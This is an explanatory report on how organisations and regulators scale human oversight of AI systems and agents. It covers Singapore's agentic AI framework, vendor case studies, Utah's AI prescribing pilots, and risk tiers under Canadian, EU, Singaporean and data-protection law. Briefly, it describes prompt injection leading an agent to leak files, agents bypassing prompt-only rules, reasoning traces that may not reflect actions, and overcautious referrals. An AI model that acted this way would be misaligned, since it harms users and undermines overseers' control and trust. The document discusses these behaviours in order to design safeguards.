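Adults can refuse an investment recommendation, but many can't judge the product, and they may not discover a mistake for years. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are unsuitable, that customers follow half of these, and that they lose 10% of their investment when they do. The expected loss is then 0.25% of the sum. If an adviser charges $25 for a review and catches 60% of unsuitable recommendations, the review pays for itself above about $17,000, ignoring any good recommendations that the adviser wrongly rejects. A firm could therefore have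 an adviser review recommendations for larger sums and let the system handle someone who puts $50 a month into a broad fund.

Whatever the sum, an adviser should also approve any recommendation to borrow money to invest, or to buy something the customer can't easily sell, because the loss could be far more than 10%. The smaller recommendations still need a supervisor who watches for herding and can stop the system. If the firm presents its recommendations through a chatbot, it should measure how often customers follow them before assuming that half will decline.

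## AI agents that act on their own recommendations

An AI agent plans and takes actions over several steps, such as buying goods or changing records. An agent that chooses the wrong product may also buy it, so the customer can no longer protect herself by declining. In the earlier food shop example, a hundred unsafe recommendations caused two allergic reactions, because customers bought only ten of the products. An agent that bought all hundred would cause 20 reactions if customers ate the same share of the products bought, even though its choices were no worse than the recommendation system's.

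An agent also makes many decisions in one task. To restock a kitchen, it might read last month's orders, search several shops, choose 30 products and pay. Misreading an old order usually does little harm, but choosing the wrong snack for a child with a nut allergy could do a lot. A mistake in one step can also cause mistakes in later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the result, it completes only about 82% of its tasks correctly.

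A single rating for the whole agent would be too strict for most of its actions or too lenient for a few, so a company has to rate each type of action separately. It also has to consider how actions combine, since reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can leak the file. A prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page, could cause such a leak. IMDA recommends looking for these risks by mapping how untrusted data could move through an agent's work.

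### Singapore's factors for agents

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as a guide for organisations that build their own agents or use those of other companies. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework keeps the two questions of the 2020 matrix, which it calls impact and likelihood, and lists factors that affect each.

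| | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | Tolerance for error | Summarises internal meetings | Makes financial transactions |
| | Sensitive data | Sees public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| | Access to external systems | Uses internal tools | Sends data to other companies' systems |
| | Scope of actions | Reads a database | Changes a database |
| | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the company |
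| **Likelihood** | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| | Task complexity | Lists action points from a meeting | Applies a nuanced policy on sharing data |
| | Exposure to external systems | Reads an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web |
| | Outside provider | Built and run in-house | Supplied by a vendor that discloses little |
| | System complexity | One agent, fixed sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

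External systems appear twice because an agent that can send data outside the company can do more damage, and one that reads data from outside is easier to trick.

IMDA says that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how much people are involved. As with Krafft and colleagues' scale, a company should therefore rate the agent as if nobody checked its actions.

IMDA still sets no cut-offs and leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. But many of the factors are facts about the system, and teams can agree on those more easily than on how severe a harm would be.

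A company can also change these facts without employing a reviewer, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete records. IMDA prefers such limits to written instructions about what not to do. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through chat apps, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. The pharmaceutical company MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

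### Degrees of involvement and checkpoints

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, which mix the three levels in different proportions.

| IMDA's name | When a person must approve | Level of human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Human-in-the-loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment | Human-in-the-loop for those steps, human-over-the-loop for the rest |
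| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Human-in-the-loop for those steps, less for the rest |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the work later | Human-out-of-the-loop, unless someone watches live and can step in |

In the two middle arrangements, almost everything depends on which steps count as significant or critical. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint, points at which the agent must obtain approval before it goes on:

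- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Irreversibility alone is too broad a test for requiring approval. Nobody can unsend an email, but an agent that sends 300 appointment reminders a day shouldn't need approval for each one. It would make more sense to require approval for messages that promise something or contain personal data. A checkpoint for atypical behaviour can catch mistakes that nobody thought to list, but it won't catch a mistake the agent has made from the beginning, because that mistake looks normal.

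It also matters where in the process a person checks the agents' work. X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, requires human approval at key stages such as the shortlist and the final selection. But a recruiter who approves a shortlist of ten from 200 applicants doesn't necessarily look at the 190 the agents left out. If wrongful rejection is the main harm, someone also has to review a sample of the rejected applicants.

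People can approve an agent's plan instead of each step. IMDA suggests letting them edit the plan before the agent starts, which gives them more influence than a series of yes-or-no questions. Since an agent may depart from the approved plan, the software should stop it if it does.

If the approver is unreachable, or the agent attempts something for which no approval policy exists, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, so that it can't proceed without approval. If the action went ahead after ten minutes without an answer, the approver would only be supervising the agent, and might not be watching. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, so a company should place the checkpoint before the first step that it can't safely interrupt. IMDA also recommends testing before launch whether the agent asks for approval when it should, and tracking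 reviewers' override rates and response times afterwards.

### Dayos and its IT tickets

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads each employee's request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

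| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the employee confirms the proposed solution |
| 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

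A reviewer audits some of the automated tickets every two weeks (Dayos writes "biweekly", which could also mean twice a week). Dayos considers this enough because it regards every action in the group as reversible.

When an AI agent grants access requests on its own, revoking access may not undo the harm of a wrong decision. An engineer can revoke access in a minute, but if the agent lets a salesperson into the payroll folder, he may read everyone's salary before anyone notices. The harm depends on what data is exposed, so "access request" is too broad a category to rate. Access to a shared calendar could stay automated, while access to salaries or medical records should need approval from whoever is responsible for the data. Having the employee confirm the request gives no protection here, because the employee is the one who wants access.

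The audits might not find the mistake either. Suppose that the agent resolves 1,000 tickets every two weeks, that ten of them wrongly grant access, and that the reviewer checks 50 at random. She has only about a 40% chance of seeing even one of the ten. Any she does see will have been open for a week on average. (The figures are invented.)

Granting access also usually means changing someone's permissions, which Dayos forbids the agent to do. Dayos may have only administrator rights in mind, but it doesn't say which permission changes it forbids. The agent classifies the tickets itself, so if it mistook a forbidden request for a routine one, it could carry out the request without an engineer. Dayos could prevent this by giving the agent a login with no rights over sensitive systems, so that a misclassified request would fail.

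For each automated action, the reviewer can read a record of the agent's reasoning and confidence. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so the reviewer should also check what changed in the system.

All of this comes from Dayos, which sells the platform behind the agent. Its press release, *Singapore IMDA Defines What Qualifies as Agentic AI* (2026), presents the case study as proof that the product works. According to the case study, the replacement took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. It doesn't include how many actions were wrong or how many proposed fixes the engineers rejected. The case study shows that a company can sort an agent's actions by harm, but not that Dayos sorted them correctly.

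### Approvals by type of action

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, sets approval requirements according to the agent's next action. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy software. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit files, fetch something from the web or run a command. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. Separate rules determine whether CodeBuddy can use an outside tool freely, must ask first or can't use it at all.

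These rules are a compromise between keeping control and avoiding fatigue. Suppose a task involves reading 80 files, making 30 edits, running eight different commands and fetching two web pages. If the engineer had to approve every action, she would face 120 requests and would probably stop reading them. Under Tencent's defaults she might face 11: one for all the edits, eight for the commands and two for the web pages. But she would then approve 29 of the edits without seeing them, which is usually acceptable if she can inspect and undo them before the software goes live.

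It is less clear why permission to run a command should last longer than permission to edit a file, since a command can delete files or send them elsewhere. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring commands and asking for approval again when one looks suspicious. For example, if an engineer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval, but only if the monitor detects the change.

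Unrestricted reading raises the same problem as Dayos's access requests, because files may contain passwords or customer data. Tencent recommends stricter settings for projects that contain secrets or connect to live systems, and looser ones for prototypes. Either the user or the organisation can choose the settings, but the organisation should set a minimum that engineers can't lower, because an engineer annoyed by the agent's requests could otherwise loosen the settings too far.

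CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. Before it backs up a database, for instance, it says where it will save the copy and that it won't alter the original. This helps an engineer who can't easily read the command, but she then has to rely on the agent's description of its own action. Tencent gives no figures on how often engineers refuse a request or approve a harmful one.

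### Agents that shop

Clothing recommendations are safe when the customer can look at a shirt and decide not to buy it. A shopping agent that buys on its own removes that step. The most obvious replacement is a spending limit above which the agent must ask the customer before buying.

Price is a poor measure of the harm, however. Suppose a shopper sets the limit at $100. The agent must ask before it buys a $400 jacket that she can return for free, but it can buy a $60 concert ticket for the wrong night without asking. She could mail the jacket back, but she would lose the $60 she spent on the ticket. The agent could also buy a $4 snack with nuts in it without asking, even if she is allergic. A limit on what she could lose would protect her better, with separate rules for allergens, subscriptions and sellers she has never used.

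The earlier calculation for reviewing an AI system's outputs also works for confirmations. In an invented example, a confirmation takes 20 seconds of the shopper's time, worth 10 cents, the agent is wrong in 5% of purchases, and she notices 80% of its mistakes. Confirming is then worthwhile whenever a wrong purchase would cost her more than $2.50, or more than $25 if the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time. This calculation ignores good purchases that she wrongly rejects. A new agent should therefore ask about nearly everything and ask less once it has proved reliable.

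The buyer, the seller and the payment company also need a record they can use in a dispute, showing both what the buyer authorised and what the agent paid. IMDA recommends that agents handling financial transactions use standard commerce protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging information. It lists protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay and notes that the field is changing quickly.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, keeps such a record for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation specifying which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation, blocks anything outside it and keeps a log that nobody can alter without detection. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, so its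 account has the same weakness as Dayos's. The design would also suit shopping. A buyer could authorise an agent to buy one pair of running shoes in her size, for up to $100, from a seller that accepts returns.

An authorisation like this stops the agent from exceeding its limits, but not from making mistakes within them. Terminal 3's ceiling is the total of base salaries plus a margin. If salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay one employee by $20,000 without reaching the ceiling. Likewise, proof that a shopper authorised running shoes under $100 doesn't show that she wanted the pair she received.

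Contracts and consumer law determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong purchase. The fairest rule is probably that whoever could most easily have prevented the loss pays for it.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeded the buyer's limit | The company that runs the agent or checks the payment |
| The agent misread a clear request | The company that runs the agent |
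| The seller's page misled the agent | The seller |
| The buyer asked for the wrong thing | The buyer |

The company that runs the agent has an incentive to put every case in the last row, arguing that the buyer accepted whatever fell within the limit she set. This "customer decides" argument is weaker here because she decided much less. The company might also earn a commission from the seller. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot had to persuade people to choose sponsored books, but an agent with permission to buy wouldn't have to persuade anyone. IMDA advises organisations to settle obligations in their contracts with agent suppliers, but a shopper can't negotiate an app's terms. She needs a default that favours her, such as a right to cancel for a few hours before the seller ships the order.

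### Widening autonomy in stages

A company can require a person to approve every action at first, then relax the requirement as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The system can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

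In the first phase of Utah's prescription renewal pilot, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. In the second, the system may send renewals directly to the pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a doctor. Accounts of the checks in that phase differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample.

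According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The new rule is much better because the pilot covers 191 drugs, and 250 prescriptions is little more than one for each. Under the old rule, the system could have gained autonomy over a psychiatric drug because it had handled blood pressure tablets well.

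If none of the 250 prescriptions in a group contains a serious mistake, the 3/*n* rule excludes only error rates above about 1.2%, which would still allow about 120 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals. The office therefore also has to limit how much harm one mistake can do, mainly through its choice of drugs. It has removed two from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

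Seven months into the programme, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement's initial term ran to October 2026, and the office must decide on any extension. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme despite criticism.

Results from the first five months look encouraging but are hard to interpret. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% figure favors the system because only the disagreements got a second review, and a second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved. The reviewers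 worked for Doctronic and could see the system's recommendation, so automation bias may also have raised the 91% figure. The State of Utah has begun an independent evaluation and notes that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other.

The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy as welcoming overcaution in a new system. The office is right not to hurry, since an unnecessary referral takes some of a doctor's time while a wrong renewal can injure a patient. About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence yet that the pilot helped patients.

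Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. It complained that it learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This answers the objection only for the first phase, because the later phases are meant to end the review of every refill by a doctor.

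Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even if she never sees it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. The office now requires companies in the programme to carry insurance that covers AI-related harm or to self-insure, and it forbids broad disclaimers of liability.

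Utah has since set a stricter numerical condition for Nolla Health, whose system began prescribing eight acne creams and gels on 5 October 2026. Unlike Doctronic's system, it can start a treatment. HealthDay reports that doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the system sends them, and review those for the next 400 weekly, after they are sent. Doctors then check at least 10% once a month. To leave the first stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that excludes certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. Doctronic's 91% is below the 95% threshold, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

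An agreement rate can be misleading in a small sample. A system that doctors would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. Utah reduces this risk by making the stages reversible. After a severe adverse event or a critical failure, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and have doctors review every prescription again. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes similar phased oversight for two other pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy.

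A company that copies this method should set the conditions before it sees the results, apply them to each type of action, and have someone other than the agent's supplier judge the disagreements. The medical board chose the supervisor for Nolla's reviews. The company also has to match the final stage to the harm. A monthly 10% check misses nine in ten mistakes and may find the tenth weeks later. That is tolerable when mistakes usually cause dry or peeling skin, but it wouldn't be for a heart drug.

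## Risk tiers in law and regulation

In Utah, the state decides when a company may stop having doctors check its system's prescriptions. Companies that use PDPC's matrix make such decisions themselves, by judging how much harm their systems could do. Some laws and regulators make part of this judgment for companies by sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, each with duties attached.

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. Under PDPC's framework, the employer could argue that a wrongful rejection does little harm because the applicant can apply elsewhere, and let the software reject people by itself. That argument would be unlikely to succeed under the European Union's AI Act (2024), which lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use.

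In practice, the organisation that built the system or wants to use it usually decides which tier the system belongs in. Rules differ in what they require at each tier. Canada requires a person to make certain decisions, whereas the EU mostly requires that a person be able to step in.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions, meaning decisions that are made under legal powers and affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. It also applies when an officer makes the final decision with the software's help, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

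Before a system goes live, the department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The Secretariat's guide, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, describes 65 questions about risk, each worth points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
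| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 |

The score as a percentage of 169 gives the impact level, and the level determines whether the system may decide alone.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may |
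| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must |

The last column follows the directive as it stood before the government amended it in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed wording that kept the line between Levels II and III and described the human role on each side. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system, which is closer to human-over-the-loop than to no human involvement. At the higher levels, they would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness before deciding. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main changes the government made, including more transparency, more accountability for senior officials and better testing, and doesn't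 mention moving the line.

#### How precautions lower the level

Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting the people affected, checking the quality of its data and giving them a way to challenge decisions. These are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them (62 points) may deduct 15% from its raw impact score, and one that earns fewer may deduct nothing.

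Take a system with a raw score of 90.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 90 | 90 |
| Deduction | 0 | 13.5 |
| Current score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of 169 | 53% | 45% |
| Level | III | II |
| Final decision | A person must make it | The system may make it |

One point for, say, a better audit trail can therefore remove the requirement that a person decide. The same can happen to any system with a raw score between 86 and about 100. If the department makes 100,000 of these decisions a year and each would take an officer ten minutes, the point saves nearly 17,000 hours of work. (The volume and the time are invented.)

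The deduction treats all mitigation measures as substitutes for a human decision-maker, although only some of them make harm less likely. Better data prevents some wrong decisions, and a good appeals process lets people get others reversed. Protecting people's privacy also earns points, but it doesn't help someone who is wrongly refused a benefit.

#### What the score measures

The level descriptions are about effects on people, but the score also counts many other factors. A system with every point for impact and none in any other area would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, and land at Level II. A system with no points for impact could reach 117, or 69%, and land at Level III. Neither case is likely, since a system that can do severe harm will usually also score points for its data and for the people it serves. Still, under this scoring, the fact that a decision is irreversible doesn't by itself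 guarantee that a human will make it.

The score has a clear advantage over PDPC's matrix because it provides cut-offs. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, and anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the answer they dispute.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never investigated how its system affects disabled people could get a safer rating than one that investigated and found a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be more cautious and encourage departments to find out.

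Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system they built. They also have to update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A department that has carried out the measures a level requires still has to complete a new assessment with updated information before the level can be lowered.

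### The EU AI Act's list of purposes

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on a larger group that it calls high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on lifts. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The uses listed there include assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance.

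EU lawmakers judged the severity and probability of harm once for each purpose on their list of high-risk uses, so no one has to estimate either to apply the list. An AI system that a bank uses to assess individual borrowers is high-risk even if its model is excellent and the loans are small.

#### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk category. An exempt system must do one of four kinds of task and pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision.

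| Task | Example from the Act's preamble |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Finding duplicates among applications |
| Improving work that a person has already finished | Polishing the language of a document |
| Detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions | Flagging grades that don't fit a teacher's usual pattern |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating documents |

A system that detects such departures also mustn't replace or influence the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews the case.

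The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Software that ranks job applicants does this, so it stays high-risk even if its maker calls the ranking "preparation" for a recruiter's decision. Software that only converts applicants' CVs to a common format could qualify for the exemption.

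The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market and show that record to regulators if they ask. A regulator that disagrees can require the company to treat the system as high-risk, and can fine the company if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

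#### Oversight in proportion to risk

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but high-risk status doesn't mean that a person must approve every output. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

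Both human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop oversight can meet this standard. An employer might have a recruiter approve each rejection, while a water utility might have an engineer watch the system and take over when necessary. The tier requires oversight, but the company must still decide how much, and the severity and probability of harm are the obvious starting point. A company in the EU therefore needs something like PDPC's assessment even after the law has classified its system.

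Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. This waiver is a weakness, because a false match can do particularly serious harm in those areas.

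Grab runs its trip-allocation system human-out-of-the-loop, but the same system might well be high-risk in the EU. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk those systems that allocate tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and Grab's model considers the kinds of trip each driver likes. If the system were classified as high-risk, nobody would have to approve each allocation, but Grab would have to give someone the means and authority to intervene.

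These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most uses on the Annex III list and from August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until December 2027, a company that uses AI to rank job applicants in the EU has no duty under Article 14 to have anyone oversee the system, although other laws, including data protection law, already apply. The delay gives companies more time to design proper oversight but leaves applicants with less protection.

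### Singapore's rules for banks and insurers

Singapore's financial regulator leaves more of the risk rating to each company. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents.

An institution first makes an inventory of its uses of AI, and then assesses how much risk each one poses. In the draft, this assessment had three dimensions, which Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's analysis, explains:

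- impact, the possible consequences for the institution, its customers and others if the AI fails
- complexity, which depends on the technology, its application and the data it uses
- reliance, which depends on how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people oversee it.

The final guidelines clearly keep two of the three factors in substance. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that assessments under the guidelines should consider factors such as the potential consequences of poor performance, which correspond to impact, and the extent of the AI's autonomy, which corresponds to most of reliance. The article doesn't mention complexity, but it presents the two factors as examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that MAS dropped the third.

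Risk assessments should keep complexity as a factor. Suppose one bank scores borrowers with a six-input formula, while another uses a language model that reads their bank statements. Both systems decide alone, and a wrong refusal does the same harm, so an assessment based only on consequences and autonomy would rate them alike. But staff at the first bank can check by hand why the formula refused someone, whereas the language model may fail in ways no one at the second bank has thought of.

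The draft's definition of reliance is circular in the same way as Krafft and colleagues' scale, because planned human review lowers the rating. An institution can avoid this by rating each use once without the planned oversight, to see whether that oversight is needed, and once with it, to see how much risk remains.

#### Uses that need only basic policies

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) doesn't expect a full risk programme for a chatbot use if poor performance is unlikely to have a material adverse effect on the institution, its customers or other stakeholders. Basic policies, such as a rule against entering client information, are enough for these uses. According to The Straits Times, MAS gives the examples of drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny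 and stronger controls.

The final test improves on the draft because it is based directly on consequences. As Hogan Lovells describe it, the draft let an institution rely on basic policies if AI wasn't an integrated part of its business processes. That test depended on AI's place in the organisation, which is only loosely related to harm. An analyst who occasionally asks a chatbot whether a customer can afford a loan hasn't integrated it into the institution's processes, but a wrong answer could still cost the customer her savings.

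The examples are less reliable than the test. An email that gives a customer the wrong date for ending her mortgage deal could cost her thousands of dollars, and marketing materials can mislead people about a pension. An institution should therefore check what an email or advertisement is about before deciding that basic policies are enough.

The guidelines take effect in two stages, on 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The first stage covers the board's oversight, the inventory and the risk assessments. The second covers the controls that depend on those assessments, including testing, monitoring and human oversight.

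For a year, then, an institution may have rated a use as dangerous but not yet have to meet MAS's expectations for human oversight of it. The order makes sense because a bank can't match its controls to a risk it hasn't assessed. But a bank that has already found a serious risk has no good reason to wait until 2028 to assign someone to oversee it.

MAS tells institutions what to consider when rating risk, names a few uses at the high and low ends, and lets them decide how to meet its expectations according to the nature and scale of their use of AI. Canada, by contrast, puts each use in a numbered tier. Hogan Lovells call MAS's draft guidelines non-binding but think MAS is increasingly likely to examine how institutions govern AI during routine inspections. If it does, a bank will have to defend its ratings to inspectors who have seen its competitors' ratings, which is more than PDPC's framework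 requires of a company.

MAS also holds institutions accountable for AI they buy from others. If a bank can't reduce the risks of a supplier's system to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the system. The regulator plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether further guidance is needed for AI agents.

### Laws that ask whether a person really decided

Data protection laws instead sort decisions by whether they seriously affect someone and whether a person was really involved in making them. Because of the second criterion, a company may be able to avoid some duties by adding a reviewer.

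Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

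In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the dispute over SCHUFA's credit scores, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The credit agency therefore can't rely on the bank's loan officer to keep its scores outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. The agency needs one of the article's three grounds for allowing such decisions, and it can owe duties to people who have never been its customers.

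The CJEU's reasoning could also apply to hiring, where many employers buy ratings of job applicants from software companies. If an employer rejects nearly everyone with a low rating, the rating itself could count as the decision, even though a recruiter signs every rejection letter. The court ruled only on credit scores, however, so how far its reasoning extends will depend on how strongly each employer relies on the rating.

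#### The British and Californian tests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

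British law no longer generally restricts significant automated decisions to three grounds. It still tightly limits those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A company may automate other significant decisions if it tells the person affected about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, define human involvement in more detail. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

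| | When a person's role takes the decision outside the main rules | What follows if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The decision doesn't rest solely on automated processing, and no one draws so strongly on a score that the score is the decision | A prohibition with three exceptions, and usually a right to human intervention |
| UK | The person's involvement is meaningful | Automation is mostly allowed, with a right to human intervention |
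| California | The person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Notice, an explanation on request and a right to opt out, with exceptions |

Suppose software rates 200 job applicants as weak and a recruiter rejects 198 of them. If she spends ten seconds on each and looks only at the rating, she fails California's test for human involvement because she hasn't analysed any other information. Her involvement probably isn't meaningful under British law either, and under EU law the rating itself may count as the decision.

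Now suppose she reads each application carefully, has full authority to disagree and still rejects 198. She passes California's test and probably the British one. The EU result is less certain. The CJEU case involved a lender that refused almost every applicant with a low score, and a recruiter who agrees with the rating 99% of the time shows the same pattern. But she may agree because the rating is accurate, and a court that looked at how she worked could reasonably conclude that she made the decision herself.

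Judging by results catches an organisation that follows careful procedure only on paper, but it can be unfair to one whose software is good. A recruiter can pass a test of procedure by reading every file and still miss most errors, as many reviewers in experiments have. Neither approach requires the employer to measure what share of errors she catches. An employer that deliberately inserted errors among the ratings to measure this would have much better evidence that her involvement was meaningful than a policy allowing her to disagree would provide.

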